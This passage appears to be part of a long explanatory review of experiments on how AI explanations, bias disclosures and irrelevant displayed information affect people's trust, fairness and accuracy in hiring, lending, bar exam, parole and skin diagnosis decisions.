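Disparity = |share of women professors called teachers − share of men professors called teachers|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, whichever gender is misclassified more often. Suppose people judge ten women and ten men who are all professors, and call four of the women and two of the men teachers. The disparity is |40% − 20%|, or 20 percentage points. A second disparity measures the opposite error, calling a teacher a professor.

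Without highlighting, the real figures were close to that example:

| Error | Women | Men | Disparity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a professor a teacher | 41.3% | 21.9% | 19.3 |
| Calling a teacher a professor | 39.9% | 58.9% | 19.0 |

Highlighting gendered words halved the first disparity, to 9.7 points, and also reduced the second. This can happen without better judgement. The AI called six women teachers, but three of them were professors. If someone who had followed the AI's advice on all six now overrides it for one professor and one teacher, they correct one error and make another, so their accuracy stays the same. But they now call two of the three professors teachers instead of all three, which narrows the gap between women and men.

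People who saw gendered words highlighted mistook fewer women professors for teachers, but the disparity narrowed partly because they also mistook more men professors for teachers. Neither change is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.083 and 0.078), so the halved disparity is less certain than it looks.

Highlighting relevant words widened both disparities. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that this led people to reinforce the stereotype, because errors in favour of men grew more than errors in favour of women. But people who saw relevant words misclassified more teachers as professors, among both men (p = 0.011) and women (p = 0.013). A simpler possibility is that highlighted words such as "research" made people more likely to answer "professor", regardless of gender. They would then override the AI less often for men, whom it usually classified as professors, and more often for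 women, whom it usually classified as teachers. If so, greater trust in the AI is only part of the explanation.

The mix of biographies also made indiscriminate overriding look harmless. Half of the stereotyped advice was wrong, so rejecting more of it at random did not lower accuracy on average. With a system that is right in 80% of cases, random overriding would create four new errors for every one it corrected. And if the system's errors contradicted the stereotype, overriding stereotyped advice would correct none of them.

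### Why a model that ignores gender can still be unfair

People rated the model with relevant words highlighted almost a point fairer than the one with gendered words highlighted, although both gave the same advice and mistook the same three women professors for teachers. The ratings were reasonable enough, since the questions were about the AI's procedures, and most people would rather have a recruiter look at "faculty" than at "she". But the ratings didn't reflect whom the errors harmed. The researchers selected biographies on which the models agreed, so the two may not have been equally biased on the whole collection.

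Fairness through unawareness is the idea that a model is fair if it does not use sensitive attributes. But proxies can carry the same information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that refuses loans to everyone in a postcode where many people have defaulted, which harms people of a certain racial origin if postcode and origin correlate. Surnames and occupations can also act as proxies. Earlier research on the biographies found that error gaps between women and men persisted after the researchers removed pronouns and other explicit signs of gender.

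Removing every proxy is harder than removing one column from a data set. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes a way of detecting proxies and points out that common measures of association can miss a link that holds for only part of a group. A factor can also be both a proxy and a legitimate reason. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) try to separate the two by comparing people from different groups who have the same aptitude for the task. Their method identifies which factors acted as unjustified proxies in a single decision, and they demonstrate it on examples from German credit data. However, someone first has to define aptitude and decide who counts as equally able, and much of the disagreement about fairness is about those choices.

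Leaving out a sensitive attribute can make a model less fair. Suppose a career break predicts late repayment among men but not among women. A model that cannot use gender penalises everyone with a career break equally, and so turns down women who would have repaid. A model that uses gender could apply the penalty only to men and make fewer errors about women. US law would not let a lender do this, but the example shows that a model can use gender without treating women worse. People seem to recognise this when someone explains it. Schoeffer and colleagues cite studies in which people objected less to sensitive factors after learning that the factors made a model more accurate or equalised its error rates.

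### Telling people about the bias

If highlighting a factor is a poor guide to unfairness, designers could instead tell decision makers how fairly the system treats different groups, as Schoeffer and colleagues suggest. Goyal and colleagues had tested a version of this in 2023, in the loan experiment that compared a protected factor (gender) with a proxy for it (university).

They measured fairness by demographic parity, the share of women approved divided by the share of men approved. A value of 1 means equal approval rates. The model approved 40% of women and 60% of men, which gives 0.67. This is below 0.8, the level under which US anti-discrimination practice treats a gap as evidence of harm to a group. Unlike error-rate disparity, demographic parity doesn't depend on who would have repaid.

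The disclosure came after participants had judged ten applicants, and it included the model's failure on this 80% test. Participants who saw universities but were not told which ones were linked to women instead read a general warning about proxies, which used postcodes and race as its example. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

This table shows how the parity of people's own decisions changed. An asterisk marks the changes that were significant after a correction for the number of tests:

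| What changed | Gender shown | University shown, general warning | University shown, link to women disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added the chart, before any disclosure | −0.13* | −0.10* | −0.10* |
| Disclosed the bias to people without the chart | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Disclosed the bias to people with the chart | +0.09 | +0.10* | +0.16* |
| Added both, compared with neither | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

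The first row has one result for both university columns, because those groups had received the same information up to that point.

Disclosure helped most when people had the chart and knew which universities were linked to women. They knew that the model was biased, which factor carried the bias and how much that factor had counted against each applicant. People who had the same facts but no chart rated the model 0.42 points less fair on a five-point scale, yet their decisions barely changed. They knew that some of the advice was unfair but could not see how much the university had mattered in any one case.

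A general warning also left some people unsure what to do. One participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but wrote that they "don't quite know how to discern that from these charts". Even after the full disclosure, some participants struggled to remember which universities admitted men. A designer could fix that by putting the information next to the university's name instead of on an earlier screen.

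The results for gender are harder to interpret. Parity rose by the same 0.09 with and without the chart, and neither rise was significant. But with the chart, people approved significantly more women after the disclosure, an increase of about eight percentage points. Many of them could already see the bias, and the disclosure did not change how fair they thought the model was. The disclosure seems to have affected what they did about the bias more than whether they noticed it.

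Two features of the design make the effect of disclosure uncertain. Every participant received some disclosure before the second set of applicants, so the study had no group whose decisions could have changed through practice alone. Participants also read in the disclosure that decision makers should follow the 80% rule, so some may have approved more women to meet that expectation.

People who trusted AI more in general were less likely to see that the model was unfair when it used university as a proxy, but general trust made no significant difference when the factor was gender. The people most inclined to follow a system may therefore most need an explicit warning about its proxies.

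### Why gendered words and gender bars had different effects

Highlighting gendered words in the biographies made people's errors more equal between women and men, while showing a gender bar on the loan chart made approvals less equal. One likely reason is that the loan chart also showed legitimate factors, such as the loan amount and the applicant's job, which can give people a reason to keep a biased prediction. One participant who accepted a prediction that a woman would repay late wrote that the other negatives "still point towards being late". The biographies had only gendered words highlighted, so a reader who rejected those had no other reason to accept the advice.

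The tasks also differed in how easily people could judge for themselves. Biographies contain clues that people can weigh, and participants were moderately good at this without any highlighting. Few people know how a loan applicant's occupation or home state affects repayment, so participants may have relied on the chart. Most real systems, like the loan model, mix ordinary and sensitive factors, so it is risky to expect that people will correct for a sensitive factor when they are shown it.

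### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment in which people chose candidates of different races at equal rates on their own, but picked the candidates favoured by a race-biased AI up to 90% of the time when they saw its recommendations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. Lists tended to be fairer when recruiters deliberated more. Both results suggest that a display of an AI's criteria has to protect users' own judgement, which may start out fairer than the AI's advice, although neither result concerns explanations.

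More explanation does not reliably provide that protection. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* found that people most often called an unfair model fair when they saw the most explanatory information. The study borrowed its fairness questions from Goyal and colleagues.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct new test of showing people the bias itself. Its chart shows how strongly the AI is biased for or against an ethnic group overall, rather than explaining a prediction, and has a bar for each factor's contribution to that bias. The 48 participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from real criminal records. The researchers used each criminal history for Black and white men and women alike, so that no group had a worse record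 than another.

Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI advice and 32 with advice and the bias chart, in varying order. Daish and colleagues compared each person's accuracy across groups of candidates. The average accuracy gap between Black and white candidates was 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with advice and the chart. The gap between women and men also fell, from 24.5 to 17.2 and then to 11.0, although the chart covered only ethnic bias.

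The different numbers of decisions could produce this pattern by themselves. If someone treats all groups alike and has a 60% chance of being right about each candidate, roughly the participants' accuracy, luck alone will produce an average gap of about 27 points with four candidates per group, about 19 with eight, and about 14 with sixteen. The gaps in the study were no larger than these, so the results are weak evidence that the chart reduced bias, or even that participants were biased to begin with. This calculation suggests that the unequal numbers matter a great deal, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation before the study that they would not.

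Other results from the study do not depend on counting gaps in this way. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, and people agreed with the AI about as often with the chart (56.6%) as without it (58.9%). Reading the chart closely could not have helped them, because the researchers had generated its figures at random and made the advice right half the time. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias in 65% of cases and its direction in 60%. They found the version with the chart harder to use. Repeating the study with equal numbers of decisions and a system that is actually biased would show whether people can use such a chart to make fairer decisions.

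## Bar exam predictions: irrelevant detail that raises trust

Daish and colleagues added a chart to make an AI's bias visible, but extra material on the screen can also distract from bias. In the 2026 study *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani showed people predictions from a model that nobody should use, along with accurate information irrelevant to how the model made them. People who saw the most information followed the model more often, including when it was wrong.

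### A bad model with a good score

The model predicts whether people will pass the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass before they can practise. It uses only race and sex, and predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass. These predictions are correct for 93.7% of the candidates in the data.

The model is less accurate than a prediction that every candidate would pass. The data come from a national study by the Law School Admission Council, which followed people who started law school in 1991. LSAC (1998) reported that 94.8% of the 23,086 participants eventually passed.

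LSAC also found that 77.6% of African American candidates passed, and that men and women passed at the same rate. So more than three quarters of the model's "fail" predictions should be wrong. The table below applies these percentages to 2,000 candidates. It assumes that 40 are Black men, about the number needed to produce the model's accuracy.

| | Candidates | Pass | Fail | The model predicts | Correct predictions |
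|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 40 | 31 | 9 | Fail | 9 |
| Everyone else | 1,960 | 1,865 | 95 | Pass | 1,865 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,896 | 104 | | 1,874 (93.7%) |

The model's predictions are correct for fewer than a quarter of the Black men and 95% of the other candidates. Compared with predicting that everyone passes, it correctly identifies nine more people who fail but wrongly predicts failure for 31 who pass. Its low accuracy for Black men barely reduces its overall accuracy because they make up only 2% of the candidates.

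LSAC began its study because of rumours that candidates of colour passed the bar exam so rarely that some potential applicants doubted whether law school was worth the cost. The study contradicted those rumours, and the model's rule is an extreme version of them.

### More information, more agreement

Correll, Havens and Nourani recruited 83 people online and tested three displays, each with more information than the last. The added information was accurate but superfluous or irrelevant to the predictions. None of the displays showed the two factors the model used.

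| | Fullest display | Sparer display | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% | 13.1 |
| Wrong predictions followed | 89.3% | 75.3% | 14.0 |

Most candidates pass, so agreeing with this model is not always a mistake. That makes the second row more informative. Together, the two rows also imply that people followed more of the right predictions, by about twelve or thirteen percentage points if no more than half of the predictions were wrong. The fuller display seems to have made people more willing to accept whatever the model predicted, without helping them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

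With both displays, people followed wrong predictions more often than predictions in general. This can happen when a system's errors look more plausible than its correct answers, for example when it predicts that a candidate with excellent grades will pass and the candidate fails. The figure for wrong predictions may therefore include reasonable guesses, such as accepting that another candidate will pass when they fail, as well as cases where people went along with discrimination by accepting that a Black man would fail when he passed.

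The extra information also made people trust the model more, and they were most likely to call it fair when they saw the most information.

The experiment compared three displays with only 83 people, so a repeat could find a much smaller difference. The model is also far cruder than anything a responsible organisation would use. Anyone who read its rule would have noticed this, but participants were not shown the rule. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a display that looks transparent without revealing how the model decides. Its results are compatible with those of Kaufman and colleagues, who found that people lost trust in a loan model when charts showed that it used sex. People would probably have lost trust in this model too if the display had stated that it fails candidates for being Black men.

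### How accurate information can mislead

*Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, by Wall, Matzen and colleagues, introduces the term "trust junk" for design features that raise trust but have no meaningful connection to the model or its data. They adapted the term from "chart junk", the decoration that clutters graphs. From a review of research on trust in visualisations, they collected nine common claims about what makes people trust a system, such as high accuracy, more views of the data and an attractive design. Each of these factors can help people judge a system, but can also lead them to trust it more than they should.

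Wall and colleagues point out that a screen full of charts can give people a false sense of completeness. An AI insurance adviser, for example, might show its success rate, its data sources, its uncertainty and several graphs comparing policies. Few shoppers will study all of that. They may ignore most of it and choose by whatever is simplest, such as a five-star rating, yet still feel they have researched the decision thoroughly.

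Appeals to authority work in a similar way. A designer might put a respected organisation's logo next to a chart, or cite research papers on methods like the one the model uses. The papers may be excellent, but the user can't learn from them whether this particular model is any good.

Selective metrics are harder to discount, because accuracy is relevant. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports large randomised experiments in which a model's stated accuracy affected how much laypeople trusted it. But a figure like 93.7% means little unless readers know that always predicting a pass would be 94.8% accurate, and it hides the model's very poor results for Black men. The baseline and the results for Black men are both easy to calculate, and either would give a reader reason to doubt the model.

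A list of facts about the candidate can mislead readers even without a number. LSAC found that law school grades and admission test scores were the strongest predictors of passing in every group it studied. If these appear beside a prediction, readers will assume that the model used them, but this model doesn't use them. Checking the list for errors wouldn't correct that assumption, because every entry can be correct.

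But more information does not always increase trust. Wall and colleagues describe an experiment with forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in which people most trusted charts with less visual information, even though those charts were the least likely to lead them to predict the trend correctly. The disappointed learners in Kizilcec's study also trusted their grades less when they saw the raw figures. Raw grades and uncertain forecasts give people reasons to worry, whereas the details added in the bar exam study may simply have looked thorough.

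### Reasons with nothing in them

In a well-known 1978 experiment on empty reasons, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the researchers had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request without a reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. People were less likely to accept such a reason when the favour was bigger.

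A reason of this kind is called placebic, after the placebo pill. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether such reasons also work for software. They gave 30 people a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch.

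Ten people saw no explanations. Another ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten read that the app used the mother's details to work out her calorie and nutritional needs, and saw the level of certainty for each recommendation.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
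| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference in trust is striking even for such small groups. The salad result is weaker, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as four people to none about 9% of the time.

Another problem is that the placebic text included a promise as well as an empty reason. People were told they would get the best result if they chose the recommended meal, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The group without explanations never read this promise. It mattered to the choice because the instructions in the scenario were to avoid salad only if this did not affect the mother's weight loss too much. The four people in the placebic group who chose salad said they wanted the best possible result for her, so they may have responded to the promise rather than the reason.

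A larger experiment measured how people felt about an explanation separately from what they learned from it. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 Americans to choose the age at which imaginary people should claim Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. A third of them also got a useful explanation, and another third got one with no new information. To test what they had learned, participants then answered ten more cases without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy.

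People who read the useful explanations made smaller errors than those who read the empty ones, and they earned larger bonuses than either of the other groups. The empty explanations were no better than none. Participants found the useful and empty explanations equally satisfying, so a company could not have told them apart by surveying its users about their satisfaction.

Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with placebic ones as well as with no explanation. If an experiment compares a real explanation only with a bare prediction, any rise in trust may come partly from showing people more material. In the bar exam study, agreement with the model differed by 13 percentage points between displays that revealed nothing about how it worked.

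### When empty explanations fail

Other experiments have produced less consistent results. Shymanski and colleagues cite one in which empty explanations raised trust only when people thought they came from a human. In another, such explanations made human content moderators seem less biased but did not have this effect for AI moderators. In a third, people agreed with an AI more when it gave an empty explanation than when it gave none.

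Poor explanations can even make people less willing to rely on an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest were winners or losers. Some saw an AI's prediction with a "bogus" explanation, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its answer. They were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. Participants tended to stick with their own intuitions. In the cat and dog experiment by Nourani and colleagues, highlighting that made no sense to people led them to underestimate the system.

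People know more about the subjects in these cases than about the bar exam, and this may matter. Most people have an opinion about a song and can tell a cat from the grass behind it, so they can compare the explanation with something they know. Few people outside the legal profession know what predicts a bar exam result, so they are less able to check a confident prediction surrounded by a page of data, or the fluent text that made people switch their answers in the student dropout experiment. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same irrelevant information to people who know the subject and people who don't.

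### Explanations that conceal the real factors

Trust junk can be made up entirely of true statements, unlike fairwashing, which relies on an explanation that misrepresents the model. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical company that fairwashes because it fears an audit or faces complaints from people it has treated unfairly.

To test whether this was a realistic danger, they trained one model to predict income and another to predict reoffending. They then looked for simple sets of rules that mostly matched each model's predictions but appeared fairer. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions.

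| | Gap in the real model | Gap in the explanation | Cases where the two agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (women and men) | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending (Black and white people) | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The reoffending explanation contradicted the model in a quarter of cases, which an auditor with access to both should notice. Explanations of single decisions were harder to fault. The researchers examined 2,634 women whom the income model had put in the lower bracket. Each belonged to a group of similar people in which the model treated women and men unequally. For each woman, the researchers found an explanation that gave the same answer as the model but showed no gap between women and men in her group. A woman who received that explanation could not discover the unfairness from her own case.

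In the early results, the misleading explanations fitted new people slightly less well than the people they were meant to satisfy, so an auditor might have detected them by testing them on new people. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such explanations can carry over to new people and even to other models. They concluded that fairwashing will be difficult to detect in practice.

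In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, explanations that left out race and gender persuaded most of the law students who saw them to trust the system, even though the instructions warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

Letting people ask their own questions may protect them better. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other students a tool that could show how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one said they would trust the model. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result makes sense because these students could look for exactly what the misleading explanations had left out. This approach works only if the tool's answers come from the real model and users know what to ask. Law students think of race and gender straight away, but someone reviewing loans might never think to ask about women's colleges.

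## Skin diagnosis: the same reasons shown to doctors and laypeople

Both doctors and the public use AI for skin diagnosis, so it is a useful test of how much people's knowledge of a subject changes the effect of an explanation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a 2025 preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues, reports experiments with both groups, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, summarizes the published article in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which gives the same main figures for laypeople as the preprint.

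### Two tasks and four displays

Each of the 623 laypeople classified 12 photographs as showing either melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. They had first learned the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs such as asymmetry and an irregular border. The AI was right about 10 of the 12 images.

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They also saw 12 images, but most showed one of four diseases that are difficult to tell apart from a photograph, and the doctors had to type in up to three possible diagnoses. Apart from the image, they had no information about the patient. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

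In both experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence level. Each of the other three added either a heat map of the areas that influenced the AI's diagnosis, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short list of written reasons. Some participants judged each image before they saw the AI's answer, and others saw the answer first.

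Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, to generate the written reasons. They gave it the image and the diagnosis that a separate model had made, and instructed it to explain that diagnosis whether or not it was correct. GPT-4V had no access to the diagnostic model's workings, so its reasons could not reveal that model's decision criteria. The heat maps and similar images, by contrast, came from the diagnostic model.

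### Laypeople gained more and lost more

With AI, laypeople's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, below the 83.3% they would have scored by copying every AI answer. Nearly all the improvement was on ordinary moles, and they did not become detectably better at recognising melanoma.

This table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with each display:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
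|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

With written reasons, people gained 4.8 points more when the AI was right than they did with the diagnosis alone, and lost 6.5 points more when it was wrong. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, the 95% confidence interval for the difference with wrong advice runs from an extra loss of 13.7 points to a gain of 1.3. This estimate is rough because each person saw only two wrong diagnoses. The evidence is stronger for the two effects combined. Written reasons widened the gap between people's results with right and wrong advice by 11.3 points (interval 1.0 to 21.6, p = 0.032).

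Whether laypeople are better off with the reasons therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases and the effects in the table stay the same, the reasons help on average when:

4.8 × *p* > 6.5 × (1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above about 58%. The AI in the experiment was well above that level, which is why the written reasons had the best overall score. But the calculation counts all errors equally, and mistaking a melanoma for a mole is usually much worse than the reverse.

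Laypeople don't seem to have judged the reasons by their quality. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, written reasons improved laypeople's accuracy by about 9 points more than similar images did, and by about 11 more than heat maps. With good explanations, written reasons had no clear advantage over the other two. When the AI was wrong, written reasons weakened the link between laypeople's confidence and their accuracy.

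### Doctors had little accuracy to lose

Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases. AI advice raised this by 25.8 points when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, 21.6 with a heat map, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with written reasons. This is almost the reverse of the order for laypeople, but only about 38 doctors saw each display. The confidence interval for the effect of adding written reasons runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, so the reasons may have lowered accuracy considerably or not lowered it at all.

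Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues call this resilience, but the doctors were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Accuracy on this task also doesn't capture some over-reliance, because a doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice but gets the same score. Laypeople had only two answers to choose from, so each time they switched to wrong advice, they gave up a correct answer.

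The doctors also made limited use of good advice. Copying the AI would have made them right about 79% of the time, but their first diagnosis was right in only about 33% of cases. The correct disease was among their three suggestions about 60% of the time, so many doctors may have listed the AI's answer second or third. Some of their apparent resistance to wrong advice may have been reluctance to put any AI advice first.

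To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. The share who were "deferential", giving correct answers only when the AI was right, was also about 7 percentage points higher among students after adjustment (p = 0.037). However, this label also fits someone who ignores the AI but can't diagnose the cases it gets wrong. The comparison supports the idea that expertise protects people from deferring to the AI, but the doctors may simply have been better at diagnosis.

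Written reasons may have helped the doctors judge their own answers. With written reasons, the correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). When the AI was wrong, confidence also matched accuracy better with written reasons than with the other displays. This could be useful in practice, because doctors who know when they are likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a specialist.

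### How knowledge changes what a reason is worth

In Zewe (2026), *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, whereas a layperson may use the same AI explanation to form an opinion in the first place.

In one of the study's cases, for example, the AI classified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V supplied the reason "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A layperson can see in the picture that this is roughly true and remember asymmetry from the ABCDE rule. To judge whether it supports the diagnosis, they would also need to know how often harmless moles look like this.

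Suppose that 80% of melanomas are asymmetrical, but so are 60% of unusual harmless moles. If both diagnoses seemed equally likely at first, asymmetry should raise the probability of melanoma only from 50% to 57%. Someone who believes that just 10% of harmless moles are asymmetrical would raise it to 89%. These invented percentages show how two people can read the same true statement and reasonably draw very different conclusions from what they know. Chen and colleagues made a similar point when they proved that people need knowledge of their own to find a model's errors.

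Xu's account fits the laypeople's results well but the doctors' results less well, because the doctors usually had the wrong diagnosis in mind. They may still have known enough to notice when a reason didn't match the picture, but the experiment did not measure this directly.

### Clinicians who overlooked a visible fault

Clinicians in an earlier experiment started from a higher accuracy. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing problems. The clinicians saw symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and were 73.0% accurate without AI. Each then received advice from an ordinary model on some cases and from a deliberately biased model on others. About half of the clinicians also saw which parts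 of the X-ray had influenced the model.

| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the damage from the biased model by 2.3 points before rounding, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped modestly or not at all. Yet the highlighting showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

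This is strong evidence that medical training doesn't reliably protect people from bad AI advice. The clinicians knew enough about lungs to do well on their own, but to use the highlighting they also had to recognise that a bright patch over bone meant something was wrong with the model. They may have ignored the patch as irrelevant to the patient, as Müller and Klausing suspect people did with the backgrounds of the railway pictures.

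### Specialists and step-by-step reasons

Written reasons may suit specialists better than heat maps because they give specialists more to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others had advice from GPT-4, which was either a short answer with little or no reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

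Radiologists shown step-by-step reasons scored 7.2 points higher than those shown the short answer (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Those shown reasons followed more than 90% of the correct diagnoses and about 30% of the wrong ones. Those shown the short answer followed 81–90% and 25–31%, depending on whether the accompanying text was accurate. Unlike Xu's laypeople, the radiologists who saw reasons followed more good advice without clearly following more bad advice, as the expertise account predicts.

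Part of the advantage came from better advice, though. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave the short answer. That difference could raise accuracy by up to about 4.5 percentage points among people who follow 90% of correct advice. The step-by-step reasons still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for whether the advice was correct. But in cases where all versions of the advice were right or all were wrong, the difference (94.0% against 89.6%) was not significant.

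When the first suggestion in the list of five diagnoses was wrong, radiologists still followed it 63% of the time if the comments were accurate and 80% if they were not. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options can look complete and discourage doctors from considering anything else. The radiologists were specialists with an average of almost 14 years in medicine, so the form of an explanation can affect even experts.

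Other studies of specialists suggest small benefits. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025), explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless cases, by 2.8 percentage points compared with plain AI advice. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) tested AI support for recognising genetic syndromes from faces. Users found it helpful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it did little to improve their diagnoses. Experts can compare an explanation with what they know, but they may also look to it for confirmation of what they already think.

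Research on AI explanations in medical imaging has assessed trust more often than safety. Of the studies reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), 33 assessed clinicians' trust, and 24 of those reported a positive effect. Only six assessed safety, of which two reported a positive effect and two a negative one.

### Telling laypeople what the model gets wrong

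Laypeople can't quickly acquire a doctor's knowledge, but designers can tell them about a model's weaknesses. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 people in the UK. Before the task, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident ones, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction even though the patient's skin was the same.

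Everyone then saw 15 predictions about skin lesions. Each came with a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score that reflected how closely the image resembled the model's training data. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

The warning had no lasting effect on a general questionnaire about trust in the system once the researchers adjusted for people's existing attitudes to AI. Ratings of individual predictions differed between the group with the warning and the group with no examples, but the warning group had also seen examples. The group that saw one example of each kind is a better comparison because it differed from the warning group only in not getting the warning. Ventura and colleagues found no significant difference between those two groups. The study therefore provides little evidence that the warning itself changed trust. It provides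 no evidence on reliance, because participants never had to make a diagnosis or decide whether to follow one.

The researchers also measured calibration, the distance between people's trust and the AI's actual performance. For individual predictions, the set of 15 images people saw explained about 31% of the variation in this distance, while the information they had received beforehand added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how good the predictions were, but the measure could produce this result even if nobody did. Suppose two people both report 70% trust, and the AI is right in 70% of the first person's cases and 50% of the second's. The first person is perfectly calibrated and the second is 20 points off. The set of images explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself.

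Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, but participants never learned which predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from.

A general warning gives people a reason to be careful but doesn't show them which predictions to doubt. Xu and colleagues recommend showing laypeople the AI's uncertainty for each case, and having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The evidence for having clinicians answer first is mixed. Among doctors who received written reasons, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer first. That difference is only three or four doctors if the groups were equal in size. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy for doctors or laypeople.

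Warnings may also need to include an action people can take. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use the output and act on it. For the skin model, designers could ask users to take a second photo in different light and see whether the prediction changes. A layperson can do that without knowing anything about melanoma, though none of these studies tested the idea.

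## Written reasons from language models

In the skin diagnosis experiment, the written reasons came from a language model that had no access to the workings of the diagnostic system. With a chatbot, the same model usually supplies both the answer and the reasons, so the reasons look more like a first-hand account. But unlike a displayed weight, which is part of the calculation, a written reason is text the model generates like any other, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

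*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model to explain its predictions can make them less accurate, and that the same question can produce different answers and explanations each time. A lender that asks its model for explanations might therefore refuse some applicants it would otherwise have accepted.

### Good arguments for wrong answers

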